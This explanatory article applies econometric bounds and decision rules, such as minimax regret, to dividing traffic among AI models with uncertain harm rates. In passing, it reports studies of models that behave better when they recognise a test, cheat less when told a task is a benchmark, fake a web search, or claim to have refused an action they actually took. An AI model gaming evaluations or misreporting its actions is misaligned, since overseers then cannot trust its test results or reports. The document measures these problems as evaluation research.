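# Dividing traffic among AI models when their harm rates are known only within bounds

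## What is being decided, and why can more data fail to settle it?

A company that offers an AI service can often choose among several models to answer the same requests. It may run an older and a newer version of its own model side by side, or buy access to models from different suppliers. Software called a router sends each request to one of the models. The models differ in how often they cause harm, for instance by giving dangerous medical advice or writing code with a security hole. The company would like to send its traffic to the model that does the least harm, but it may not know which one that is, because it never learns of some of the harm.

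A model's *harm rate* is the number of its conversations or tasks per 10,000 that cause a specified harm. An *allocation* is the share of traffic sent to each model, with the shares adding up to one. We *concentrate* traffic when we send it all to one model, and *split* it when we give positive shares to several.

Suppose a developer has two models and knows only that, per 10,000 conversations, model A causes between 2 and 6 harms and model B causes between 1 and 12. The developer must decide what share of the traffic each model should get.

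### The set-up

The mathematics for this problem comes from econometrics, where it goes by the name of treatment choice. A planner, such as a health agency, must assign the members of a population to treatments without knowing exactly how well each treatment works. Charles Manski, an econometrician at Northwestern University, worked out much of the theory. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, writes δ for the fraction of the population that receives treatment B, which leaves 1 − δ for treatment A. Mean welfare is then the average of the two treatments' results, weighted by those fractions. With models in place of treatments and harm in place of welfare, let *a* and *b* be the harm rates of A and B. Total harm per 10,000 conversations is

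H(δ) = (1 − δ)*a* + δ*b* = *a* + (*b* − *a*)δ

If *a* is 4, *b* is 7 and a quarter of the traffic goes to B, total harm is 4.75. The formula is a straight line in δ, so total harm is lowest at one end. When *b* is smaller than *a*, each conversation moved from A to B lowers expected harm by the same amount, so the developer should move them all. When *b* is larger, the developer should move none. *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks* (Manski, 2005) gives the same result for any finite number of treatments: a planner who knows the mean outcomes assigns everyone to the best one. A developer who knew the harm rates would therefore have no reason to split traffic unless capacity were limited, so any other reason for splitting must depend on not knowing those rates.

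The formula depends on some assumptions, which later sections relax. A model has the same harm rate at 1 percent of traffic as at 100 percent, and the thousandth harm counts as much as the first. The developer cannot tell the requests apart in advance and assigns them at random, so each model gets the same mix. If A received all the medical questions, its harm rate would reflect the questions as well as the model. The developer also chooses the shares only once.

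Another assumption is that the model serving one user does not affect what happens to another. Econometricians call this individualistic treatment, and Manski (1999), in *Treatment Choice under Ambiguity Induced by Inferential Problems*, notes that researchers often make the assumption without stating it. It fails for carbon emissions. A government can regulate factories differently, but, as Manski (2009) points out in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, each factory's emissions affect everybody's climate. The assumption could also fail for AI models. If B's false claims end up on public web pages, and A later retrieves and repeats them, then A's harm rate depends on how much traffic B gets. Harm to bystanders does not by itself break the assumption, provided the developer counts it against the conversation that caused it. Manski extends the theory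 to treatments that interact in *Social Planning with Partial Knowledge of Social Interactions*.

Finally, the analysis assumes that the models are equally useful, or that the developer counts lost usefulness as harm. Manski's 2005 set-up allows for this by letting the outcome be a benefit minus a cost. If B fails on 30 more ordinary tasks per 10,000 than A does, and the developer regards ten such failures as equal to one harm, B's range moves up by 3, from between 1 and 12 to between 4 and 15. The rest of the analysis is unchanged. In the running example the models are equally useful, so no correction is needed.

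### Why a billion conversations may not be enough

A developer may not know a model's harm rate because it has seen too few conversations. Suppose that users of model A report harm in 2 of every 10,000 conversations in the long run. In the first 10,000, the developer may see no reports, or five. The standard error, which measures the typical gap between the observed rate and the long-run rate, is then about 1.4 per 10,000. It falls to 0.14 after a million conversations and to below 0.005 after a billion. This uncertainty, which comes from having a finite number of observations, is called *sampling error*, and it shrinks as data accumulate.

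Some harms are never reported. For example, a user follows wrong advice about combining two medicines, feels ill a week later and does not connect the two events. In the developer's records, this conversation looks the same as a harmless one. A billion conversations yield about 200,000 reported harms, or 2 per 10,000, and an unknown number of unreported ones. After another billion with the same results, the developer knows the reported rate to two decimal places but still does not know the total harm rate. If other evidence shows that unreported harm cannot exceed 4 per 10,000, the total rate lies between 2 and 6 per 10,000, and recording more conversations does not narrow that range.

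Econometricians call this situation *partial identification*, meaning that even unlimited data of the kind available would narrow the quantity only to a set of values. The *bounds* are the lowest and highest harm rates consistent with the data and the assumptions the developer accepts. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, credits the distinction between identification problems and sampling error to the economist Tjalling Koopmans. In 1949, Koopmans suggested imagining that the researcher knows the probability distribution that generates the observations, as if from an infinite sample. Whatever would still be unknown is an identification problem, and collecting more of the same data will not remove it.

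Election polls show how large the remainder can be. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, discuss polling from May 2024 in which 54.4 percent of respondents favoured Donald Trump and the response rate was below 1.4 percent. Without any assumption about the people who did not respond, support in the whole population could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 99.4 percent. Calling ten times as many people at the same response rate would not narrow that range. Pollsters get a single figure by assuming that non-respondents resemble respondents with similar characteristics, an assumption Dominitz and Manski do not find credible. A developer who treats a reported rate of 2 as the harm rate makes an assumption at least as strong, that every conversation without a report did no harm.

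Only a different kind of data, or a further assumption, can narrow the bounds. The developer might pay experts to read a random sample of conversations that drew no complaint, or follow up with the users. It might run an automatic detector over every conversation, but detectors' error rates are uncertain too. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) shows that bounds on a detector's sensitivity (the share of harmful cases it flags) and specificity (the share of harmless cases it leaves unflagged) imply bounds on how common the harm is, so the developer would still have an interval, though perhaps a shorter one.

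Public records of AI incidents have the same weakness. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues argue that incident counts depend on the scale of deployment, reporting delays and media attention as well as true harm rates. They divide the life of an AI incident problem into six phases. For self-driving cars, they compared the phases inferred from a public incident database with those inferred from California's mandatory reports. Agreement was close to chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.062, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. This suggests that voluntary reports can miss even the broad pattern, though the test compared only trend phases in one industry and did not measure how much harm users of a chat model leave unreported.

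Manski writes in *Social Planning under Uncertainty* (2023) that identification is "generally the deeper and more profound source of uncertainty". Whether that is true of a particular AI model depends on how long it has been in use. Sampling error can easily be the larger problem for a model released last week that has had only a few thousand conversations. After a billion conversations, hardly any sampling error is left, and the remaining uncertainty is mostly about harm the developer cannot observe.

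### Why "choose the safer one" has no answer yet

A *dominated model* is never better than some other candidate, and sometimes worse, across all the possibilities left open. Decision theorists agree that one should drop dominated options. If B's bounds were 7 and 12, A would be safer whatever the true harm rates were, and the developer could send all traffic to A without more data.

In the running example, neither model dominates. The table shows total harm per 10,000 conversations under three allocations for each of the four combinations of extreme values.

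| Harm rate of A | Harm rate of B | All traffic to A | Half to each | All traffic to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 2 | 7 | 12 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 12 | 6 | 9 | 12 |

B is safer in two rows and A in the other two. Moving all traffic from A to B could prevent up to 5 harms per 10,000 conversations or add up to 10.

Bounds on a model's harm rate show only which rates are possible. They don't make rates in the middle of the interval more likely than those at the ends. A developer who calls A safer because its midpoint is 4 and B's is 6.5 is adding an assumption that doesn't come from the data. That assumption may be reasonable, but it needs its own justification.

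Sending more traffic to B lowers total harm if B is safer and raises it if A is, so no allocation from 0 to 100 percent dominates any other. Manski wrote in 1999 that the question of how to choose among undominated options has "no unambiguously correct answer". The planner can still choose by a reasonable rule, but cannot claim that the choice is optimal. One of several such rules uses *regret*, the harm an allocation causes beyond what the best allocation would have caused.

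The table also assumes *independent bounds*, meaning that any value in one model's interval can occur together with any value in the other's. This assumption can fail when both intervals depend on the same unknown. Suppose users report 2 harms per 10,000 conversations with one model and 3 with another, and they report the same unknown fraction of harms for both, between a third and all of them. The first model's harm rate then lies between 2 and 6 and the second's between 3 and 9. The intervals overlap, but the second model's rate is always 1.5 times the first's, so the developer should drop the second model. Overlapping intervals therefore do not prove that the choice is open. The running example assumes independent bounds for A and B. Manski's main result for two treatments, in its simplest form, needs only the weaker condition that both opposite extremes are possible, which here are A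 at 2 with B at 12 and A at 6 with B at 1.

Bounds that are too narrow can make the developer discard a model wrongly. If the developer decided on thin evidence that B could not cause fewer than 6 harms per 10,000, A would dominate B and the developer would retire B. Dominitz and Manski warn of this error, in which a decision maker rules out too many possibilities and wrongly classes some options as dominated. Bounds wider than the evidence warrants lead the developer to keep options it could have discarded.

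### Where the theory comes from

The statistician Abraham Wald laid the groundwork with his statistical decision theory, set out in full in a 1950 book. He proposed judging a rule for turning data into actions by its average performance over repeated samples, in each possible state of the world. Research on bounds developed separately. The economist Ragnar Frisch derived an early set of bounds in 1934, for regressions with measurement error, but research on partial identification became a connected body of work only in the 1990s.

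Manski's *Identification problems and decisions under ambiguity* (2000) joined the study of identification to the study of decisions. Manski took the term "ambiguity" from Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 work. It means uncertainty in which the decision maker can list the possibilities but does not attach probabilities to them. An identification problem creates ambiguity because it leaves a range of possible harm rates, with no indication of which is more likely. From 2004 Manski also used Wald's theory to deal with sampling error from finite data. He and his co-authors have since applied the combined approach to vaccination, tuberculosis diagnosis, drug doses and climate policy.

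The same framework can also be applied to dividing traffic among AI models, with the developer as the planner, the models as the treatments and the conversations as the population. Dominitz and Manski write about AI, but they ask whether AI systems will handle missing data better than people do. The algebra stays the same as long as the assumptions hold. Unlike a doctor, who cannot try two drugs on the same patient from the same starting point, a developer can send a recorded request to both models and have reviewers compare the answers. But this comparison doesn't show what the user would have done with the other answer, and it misses any harm the reviewers fail to recognise.

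## How can a harm rate be bounded when part of the harm goes unseen?

A developer can miss harm because nobody reviewed the conversation, or because an automatic detector checked it and failed to flag it. The developer may also have relied on tests in which the model behaved differently from the way it behaves with users. Or the harm may have happened after the conversation ended, and no one reported it. Each of these gaps has its own formula for the lowest and highest possible harm rate.

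### Conversations that nobody reviewed

Suppose reviewers read 100 of every 10,000 conversations with a model, picking those in which the user sounded upset, and find that 2 of them did harm. Let *r* be the share of conversations reviewed, here 1 percent, and let *h*₁ and *h*₀ be the harm rates among reviewed and unreviewed conversations. The harm rate of the whole traffic is

*h* = *h*₁*r* + *h*₀(1 − *r*)

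The review reveals *h*₁ and *r* but nothing about *h*₀, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Putting in those two extremes gives the missing-outcome bound, which Manski proposed in 1989:

*h*₁*r* ≤ *h* ≤ *h*₁*r* + (1 − *r*)

The width of the bound is the unreviewed share, 1 − *r*, no matter how many conversations the model has had. In this case, the harm rate lies between 2 and 9,902 per 10,000.

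The bound can be informative when the outcome is common. If 90 percent of users answer a survey and half of those are satisfied, then between 45 and 55 percent of all users are satisfied. But the bound is nearly useless for rare harms. A developer that reviewed 99 percent of its traffic would still have an interval 100 per 10,000 wide, more than eight times the highest rate that model B in the running example could have. It would have to review 99.96 percent to get an interval as narrow as model A's, which runs from 2 to 6 per 10,000.

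Epidemiologists had the same problem in the spring of 2020, when few people had taken a test for the new coronavirus. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, calculated that by April 6 about 0.5 percent of people in Illinois, 1.7 percent in New York and 1.2 percent in Italy had been tested. Without further assumptions, the bounds on the infection rate were at least 98 percentage points wide in all three places. Manski and Molinari then assumed that untested people were infected no more often than tested people, which was plausible because tests went mainly to people with symptoms or known contact with an infected person. They also assumed that between 10 and 40 percent of negative results were wrong. Together, these assumptions lowered the upper bounds to 52 percent in Illinois, 65 percent in New York and 51 percent in Italy.

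Similarly, if the developer's reviewers pick the conversations that look worst, the unreviewed ones should be no more harmful on average, so the overall rate cannot exceed the rate among reviewed conversations, which is 200 per 10,000. That bound is still far too high to be useful. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, also quantifies how well testing targets the infected, as the odds that an infected person gets a test divided by the odds that an uninfected person does. If we replace people with conversations and assume that reviewers always judge correctly, Stoye's formula gives the following bounds for the same 2 harms among 100 reviewed conversations.

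| Assumption about how conversations reach reviewers | Harm rate per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 2 to 9,902 |
| Unreviewed conversations are no more harmful on average | 2 to 200 |
| The odds of review are at least 10 times as high for harmful conversations | 2 to 22 |
| The odds of review are at least 50 times as high for harmful conversations | 2 to 6 |

The last row matches model A's interval. This row rests on the assumption that at least a third of the harmful conversations reach the reviewers, compared with about 1 percent of the harmless ones. A developer could check this by adding known harmful conversations to the queue and counting how many get picked, but the check would only cover harms the developer already knows about.

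None of this is needed if the reviewed conversations are chosen at random, because they then have the same harm rate as the rest, apart from sampling error. Statisticians call outcomes "missing at random" when the reason they are missing has nothing to do with their values. Manski regards an ideal randomised experiment as perhaps the only setting in which scientists agree that this assumption is credible. Random review requires a large sample when harms are rare, since 10,000 random conversations with A would contain only about two to six harmful ones, too few to estimate the rate closely. It also works only if reviewers recognise harm when they see it.

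### Detectors that miss harm and raise false alarms

An automatic detector, often a language model prompted to act as a judge, can check every conversation, so no traffic goes unreviewed. But it makes mistakes in both directions. Let *w* be the share of conversations it flags. Some flags fall on harmful conversations and the rest are false alarms, so

*w* = *h* × sensitivity + (1 − *h*) × (1 − specificity)

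Suppose the developer knows only that sensitivity is at least *s* and specificity at least *c*. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* derives bounds on the harm rate from these two floors. Flags on harmful conversations make up at least *hs* of all conversations, so *w* ≥ *hs*, and the harm rate is at most *w*/*s*. For the lower bound, the detector flags at most all the harmful conversations and a share 1 − *c* of the harmless ones. Hence *w* ≤ *h* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *c*), and solving for *h* gives the left-hand side of

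(*w* + *c* − 1)/*c* ≤ *h* ≤ *w*/*s*

If the left side is negative, the lower bound is zero, and if the right side exceeds 1, the upper bound is 1. For a detector that outputs only yes or no, every harm rate in this range is consistent with the flags and the two floors, so narrowing the range requires new information.

This formula gives the intervals in the running example. The detector flags 4 of every 10,000 conversations with model A, and its sensitivity to A's harms is at least 2/3. It flags 3 of every 10,000 with model B, but its sensitivity to B's harms may be as low as 1/4. For both models it raises at most 2 false alarms per 10,000 harmless conversations, so *c* is 0.9998.

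| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags per 10,000 | 4 | 3 |
| Lowest sensitivity | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| Lower bound | (4 − 2)/0.9998 ≈ 2 | (3 − 2)/0.9998 ≈ 1 |
| Upper bound | 4 ÷ 2/3 = 6 | 3 ÷ 1/4 = 12 |

B has fewer flags than A, and yet its highest possible harm rate is twice A's. A developer that ranked the models by flags would choose B, although the flags may be fewer only because the detector misses more. This could happen if the developer had tuned the detector on conversations with A and B's mistakes looked different. (If the detector has a blind spot that affects both models, their true rates may also move together, which matters for the split.)

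People could also read the flagged conversations, since there are so few. If they confirm that at least two of A's four flags are real harms, A's harm rate is at least 2, whatever the detector's specificity. If they could tell whether each flag was real, A's interval would shrink to between 2 and 3 if exactly two were, or to between 4 and 6 if all four were. In the running example they can't always tell, because a transcript often doesn't show what the user went on to do.

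### Why an uncalibrated detector is worthless

The floors on sensitivity and specificity have to come from evidence other than the flags, usually a sample of conversations that people have correctly labeled as harmful or harmless. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* proves that without such calibration the flags carry no information about the harm rate. For example, a detector that flags 4 in 10,000 conversations at random would flag the same share whether the model caused harm in none of them or all of them. Unless the developer can rule out that its own detector works this way, the harm rate could be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

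Assuming that the detector flags harmful conversations at least as often as harmless ones does not help bound the harm rate, because a detector that flags at random also satisfies that assumption. Running the same detector repeatedly, or using several detectors, does not help either, since they may all make the same mistakes. The paper also shows that if a procedure always yields a confidence interval and covers the true rate 95 percent of the time in every possible case, then at least 90 percent of the time that interval must run from 0 to 100 percent.

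With calibration, the bounds can be informative. The paper applies them to 1,000 model responses that experts had already labelled, of which 65.0 percent were toxic. Three language models labelled the same responses.

| Labels used | Share flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Bounds on the toxic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56.2% | 0.795 | 0.871 | 49.7% to 70.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.3% | 0.662 | 0.849 | 39.1% to 73.0% |
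| Claude-2 | 27.2% | 0.345 | 0.863 | 15.6% to 78.9% |
| Number of "toxic" votes only | – | 0.601 (average) | 0.861 (average) | 34.8% to 73.1% |

All four intervals contain the true share. Treating Claude-2's flags as correct would have put the share at 27 percent. The last row gives the interval when only the number of "toxic" votes from the three models is stored. It is nearly twice as wide as GPT-4's, because the votes of a good labeller and a poor one count the same. The sensitivities and specificities in the table are estimates from the 1,000 responses. Replacing them with cautious lower limits widened the best interval, which then ran from 46.8 to 74.4 percent.

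These results do not carry over directly to rare harms. With GPT-4's specificity of 0.871, a detector would raise up to 1,290 false alarms per 10,000 harmless conversations. If the true harm rate were a few per 10,000, the lower bound would be zero. The running example's limit of 2 false alarms per 10,000 is therefore demanding, and the developer would need a very large number of labelled harmless conversations to support it. Studies of coronavirus antibodies had the same problem at infection rates of around 1 percent. Toulis (2020), in *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests*, found that when the test's error rates were unknown, the possible infection rates generally covered a wide range. If the false-positive rate was close to its estimate of about 0.5 percent, the range narrowed to 0.7 to 1.5 percent.

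It also matters which measure of accuracy the developer puts limits on. Manski and Molinari assumed that between 60 and 90 percent of negative test results were correct. Stoye objected that if up to 40 percent of people who test negative may be infected, no data can bring the upper bound on the infection rate below 40 percent, even if every test comes back negative. Likewise, a developer that assumes only that at least 99 percent of unflagged conversations are harmless can never get an upper bound on the harm rate below 100 per 10,000. Setting a minimum sensitivity avoids this, because the upper bound then falls with the flag rate.

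The floor on the detector's sensitivity has to hold for every kind of harm the model causes, including kinds missing from the labelled sample. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) had AI agents work on simulated company databases and compared each database before and after the run. Agents from one model family made a change that required prior approval but said they had refused to make it. Anyone grading the transcripts would have marked those runs as safe. If a detector catches two-thirds of the harms visible in transcripts, but half of all harms are invisible there, its sensitivity to all harms is one-third. A's upper bound would then be 12 instead of 6.

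### Methods that report a single corrected rate

Many evaluators would rather have one number than an interval. If they knew sensitivity and specificity exactly, they could solve the flag equation for the harm rate:

*h* = (*w* + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Suppose we estimate from a labelled sample that the detector catches 5/6 of A's harms and half of B's, and raises 1 false alarm per 10,000 for each. The formula gives a harm rate of about 3.6 for A and 4.0 for B, so A looks slightly safer. If the detector instead caught 80 percent of B's harms, B's rate would be 2.5 and the ranking would reverse. All these values are compatible with the floors in the running example.

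Recent methods for AI judges improve on the formula by allowing for errors in the labelled sample. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, test whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. They have people label a small sample, estimate the judge's error rates from it, and apply the judge to a much larger set. They require stronger evidence of safety when the error rates are uncertain. They found a substantial performance gap between this test and an ideal version that uses the judge's exact error rates.

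*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) starts from ranges for the judge's error rates, as the bounds above do, then picks the single failure rate that best fits the human and judge labels together. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9 percent, or up to about 30 percent when cases were also grouped by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest with few human labels. The estimate is biased if the ranges miss the true error rates. Another family of methods, prediction-powered inference, measures the average gap between human and judge labels in the small sample and corrects the large sample's estimate by that amount, without modeling the judge's errors.

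All these methods assume that the labelled sample comes from the same mix of conversations as the rest, and that the human labels are correct. The methods that model the judge's errors also assume that the judge does better than chance. Under those assumptions the harm rate is point-identified, so the estimate approaches the true rate as more labels are added. A developer can plausibly meet these conditions for moderation tasks in which a quarter of the cases are failures.

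A detector's sensitivity is much harder to estimate when harms are rare. A random sample of 1,000 conversations with model A would more likely than not contain no harmful ones, so the developer could not use it to estimate how many the detector misses. The developer would have to collect harmful examples elsewhere, from complaints or from people paid to provoke failures. Those examples are not a random sample of the model's harms, and the detector may catch them more easily than the ones nobody noticed, so a range for sensitivity is easier to defend than a single figure.

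### Tests that differ from deployment

Before release, a developer has only test results. To use them, it needs an assumption about how far the rate in deployment can be from the rate in tests. One version puts a limit on the difference. For rare harms a limit on the ratio works better, because a difference of even 5 per 10,000 would swamp the rates in question. If the two rates differ by at most a factor *k*, in either direction, and the test rate lies between *L* and *U*, then

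*L*/*k* ≤ *h* ≤ *kU*

If A's interval of 2 to 6 had come from tests instead of live traffic, widening it by a factor of 2 at each end would make it 1 to 12, the same as B's.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, provides some evidence on the size of *k*. The team took real conversations with an earlier model, cut them off after a user's message and had a new, unreleased model write the next reply. An automatic grader counted the misbehaviour in these replies and, after release, in real traffic. Across 60 comparisons, covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour and three models, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of 2 to 5 of the rates seen later.

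The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. For a test rate of 4 per 10,000, a factor of 2 gives an interval from 2 to 8 per 10,000, a factor of 5 gives 0.8 to 20, and a factor of 21 gives about 0.2 to 84. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real system, and estimate that without those differences the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. These factors do not cover harm that the grader misses, because the same grader produced both the predicted and actual rates.

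Ordinary tests resemble deployment less than these simulations do, and models can often tell that they are being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked a copy of GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from traditional tests and 5.4 percent of those from real conversations. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it. After testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Apollo Research said the model recognised tests so often that its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment, as the publication Transformer reported in September 2026.

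Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, so a test harm rate can't be assumed to be a lower bound on the rate in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions. The factor *k* therefore has to allow for errors in both directions, unless the developer has evidence about the particular model and test.

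A factor measured on one model may not hold for its successor. In a small experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Anthropic models on a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without a line saying it was part of a benchmark. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, almost a factor of 5, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The result is tentative and comes from a single task.

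Developers do not always publish the information needed to choose *k*. Anthropic reported that in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let that influence a choice. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Someone who discarded those transcripts as uninformative and assumed nothing about what the model would otherwise have done would have to return to the missing-outcome bound, with a width of 4,300 per 10,000.

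### Harm that nobody reports, or reports late

The developer can treat user reports as flags from an unreliable detector. If false reports are negligible, the reported rate is a lower bound on the harm rate. An upper bound requires knowing or assuming a minimum share of harms that users report, like the one-third assumed earlier for a model with 2 reported harms per 10,000.

Sometimes only a tiny share of harm is reported. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) examines conversations in which people in the United States seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. For 2025, one public incident database held six individual cases and another held three. Using figures published by OpenAI, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that AI systems encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 4 million conversations that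 year. The comparison is rough because the databases mostly record cases that ended in physical harm, whereas the estimate counts bad responses and assumes that other companies' systems behave like OpenAI's. Even so, nobody could have guessed the estimate from the database counts.

Mengesha and colleagues call the count in an incident database a "hard lower bound", since the true harm cannot be less than what is on record. But the count depends on what one accepts as a record. Some entries summarise many cases, including one based on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. Including such entries in the automated count raised the 2025 total in the first database from a handful to between 10,014 and 110,025. Laws that require reporting will not capture the missing harm soon, because the reporting duties in the EU's AI Act cover only high-risk systems and the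 most capable general-purpose models, and the Californian and New York laws cover only a few developers and the most serious incidents.

Monitoring systems inside companies miss failures too. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, classified 36 public incidents documented in sources such as court papers, regulatory filings and companies' own reports. In 53 percent of them, no alert went off and the failure was found only through an audit, a complaint or a manual check. The sample is small and contains only failures that were eventually found, so it cannot show what share of all failures stays hidden. Bajaj distinguishes failures that a company could have caught with a monitor it lacked from failures that no available signal would reveal. Adding a monitor can narrow the bounds for the first kind, but for the second the developer needs a different kind of evidence, such as interviews with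 users some weeks later.

Reporting delays make new models look safer than they are. Reports about January's conversations may still arrive in June, so January's count can only rise, unless some reports turn out to be false. If A has been in use for a year and B for a month, B's lower count may mean only that its users have had less time to notice or report harm. The developer should compare counts of reports received within the same time after each conversation, such as 30 days, and treat even those counts as lower bounds.

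### What narrower bounds cost

Each of these methods narrows the interval by making a stronger assumption. Stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. Ziegler (2020), in *How many people are infected?*, studied Austria's voluntary mass testing. Assuming only the direction in which volunteers differed from other people narrowed the bounds on infection a little, and stronger assumptions narrowed them a lot. Researchers in partial identification therefore usually start with the weakest assumptions and add stronger ones step by step, so that readers can stop where they no longer find them believable.

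The choice of assumption can change which model looks riskier. Suppose A's interval of 2 to 6 rested on the assumption that harmful conversations have 50 times the odds of review that harmless ones have. If the true figure were only 10, A could cause up to 22 harms per 10,000, more than B's maximum of 12.

Developers can also narrow an interval by combining sources. If several sources each give valid bounds on the same harm rate, the rate must lie within all of them, so it is at least the highest lower bound and at most the lowest upper bound. Manski gives the example of three clinicians whose patients are assumed to have the same chance of survival. The first clinician's records show that this chance is between 0.4 and 0.7, the second's between 0.2 and 0.6, and the third's between 0.5 and 1. Combining them narrows the interval to between 0.5 and 0.6. The first interval is the narrowest but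 doesn't affect the result, and the third is the widest but supplies the lower bound, so a source with vague bounds can still be useful.

In the toxicity example, by contrast, combining the three models' intervals gave no narrower a range than GPT-4's interval alone, which had both the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound. The sources must also measure the same rate. A detector that covers all traffic and a survey of American users may bound different rates.

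Combining sources also makes the result more fragile, because one wrong bound can exclude the true rate. The error is visible if the intervals don't overlap. Suppose the bounds on B's harm rate were 1 to 12 from the detector and 14 to 20 from interviews with users. No rate would fit both, so at least one of the underlying assumptions would have to be false. But intervals can overlap even when one is wrong. If the developer believes that at least one source is right but can't tell which, it has to keep every rate that any of them allows.

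## What do the main decision rules recommend when the bounds overlap?

Model A causes between 2 and 6 harms per 10,000 conversations and model B between 1 and 12. Neither dominates, so the developer needs a rule for choosing an allocation. Decision theorists have proposed several rules that each reduce an allocation's possible results to a single number, such as the most harm it could cause, and pick the allocation with the lowest number. In this example, one rule sends all traffic to B, another splits it, and the others usually send it all to A.

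### Five rules applied to the example

As before, δ is the share of traffic sent to B, *a* and *b* are the two harm rates, and H(δ) = (1 − δ)*a* + δ*b* is total harm per 10,000 conversations.

*Minimax harm* picks the δ that minimizes the largest possible value of H(δ). Wald studied this rule in 1950, and economists call it maximin when they state it in terms of welfare. With independent bounds, the worst case has both models at their highest rates, so total harm is 6(1 − δ) + 12δ = 6 + 6δ. That is lowest when δ is 0, so all traffic goes to A.

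The *optimistic rule* picks the δ that minimizes the lowest possible value of H(δ). In the best case, both models are at their lowest rates and total harm is 2(1 − δ) + δ = 2 − δ. This is smallest at δ = 1, so the rule sends all traffic to B.

*Hurwicz's rule* is a mixture of these two. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed it in 1951 for situations in which the evidence is too thin to support probabilities, as *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) recounts. The developer chooses a weight λ between 0 and 1 for the worst case, gives the best case the remaining 1 − λ, and minimises

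λ × (largest possible harm) + (1 − λ) × (smallest possible harm)

Sending everything to A scores 6λ + 2(1 − λ) = 2 + 4λ, and sending everything to B scores 12λ + (1 − λ) = 1 + 11λ. B has the lower score only if λ is below 1/7, which means the developer would have to give the best case more than six times the weight of the worst case to choose B.

*Expected harm* requires a prior, a probability distribution that represents the developer's beliefs about the harm rates. The rule minimises the average of H(δ) under that prior, (1 − δ)E[*a*] + δE[*b*]. If the developer treats every rate within each interval as equally likely, the average harm rates are 4 for A and 6.5 for B, so the rule sends all traffic to A.

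*Minimax regret* looks at the harm an allocation causes beyond what the better model would have caused alone:

R(δ) = H(δ) − min(*a*, *b*)

The rule picks the δ that minimizes the largest possible value of R(δ). Here it sends one-third of the traffic to B and two-thirds to A.

The table gives the number that each rule tries to make small, for three allocations.

| Rule | All to A | Two-thirds to A, one-third to B | All to B |
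|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax harm | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| Optimistic rule | 2 | 1.7 | 1 |
| Hurwicz's rule with λ = 1/2 | 4 | 4.8 | 6.5 |
| Expected harm, uniform prior | 4 | 4.8 | 6.5 |
| Minimax regret | 5 | 3.3 | 10 |

### Why only minimax regret splits the traffic

Under every rule except minimax regret, the developer never needs to split traffic. These rules reduce each model to one number: its highest harm rate, its lowest, a weighted average of the two, or its mean under the prior. An allocation's score is the average of A's and B's numbers, weighted by traffic, so no split can score lower than sending all traffic to the model with the smaller number. If the numbers are equal, every allocation scores the same.

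Regret works differently because the standard of comparison depends on which model is safer. The developer regrets the traffic sent to the less safe model, which could be A or B, so neither model has a single number that covers both cases.

The argument depends on harm being proportional to traffic. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, note that most of the literature makes the corresponding assumption about welfare. That assumption holds when welfare is an expected value and one person's treatment does not affect anyone else.

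For minimax harm and Hurwicz's rule, the argument also depends on the bounds being independent. Suppose the developer learned that either A causes 6 harms per 10,000 and B causes 1, or A causes 2 and B causes 12. Sending everything to A could then cause up to 6 harms per 10,000, and sending everything to B up to 12. Sending 4/15 of the traffic to B and the rest to A would cause about 4.7 in either case, so minimax harm would recommend splitting too. Splitting lowers the maximum harm only because the two models cannot be at their worst together.

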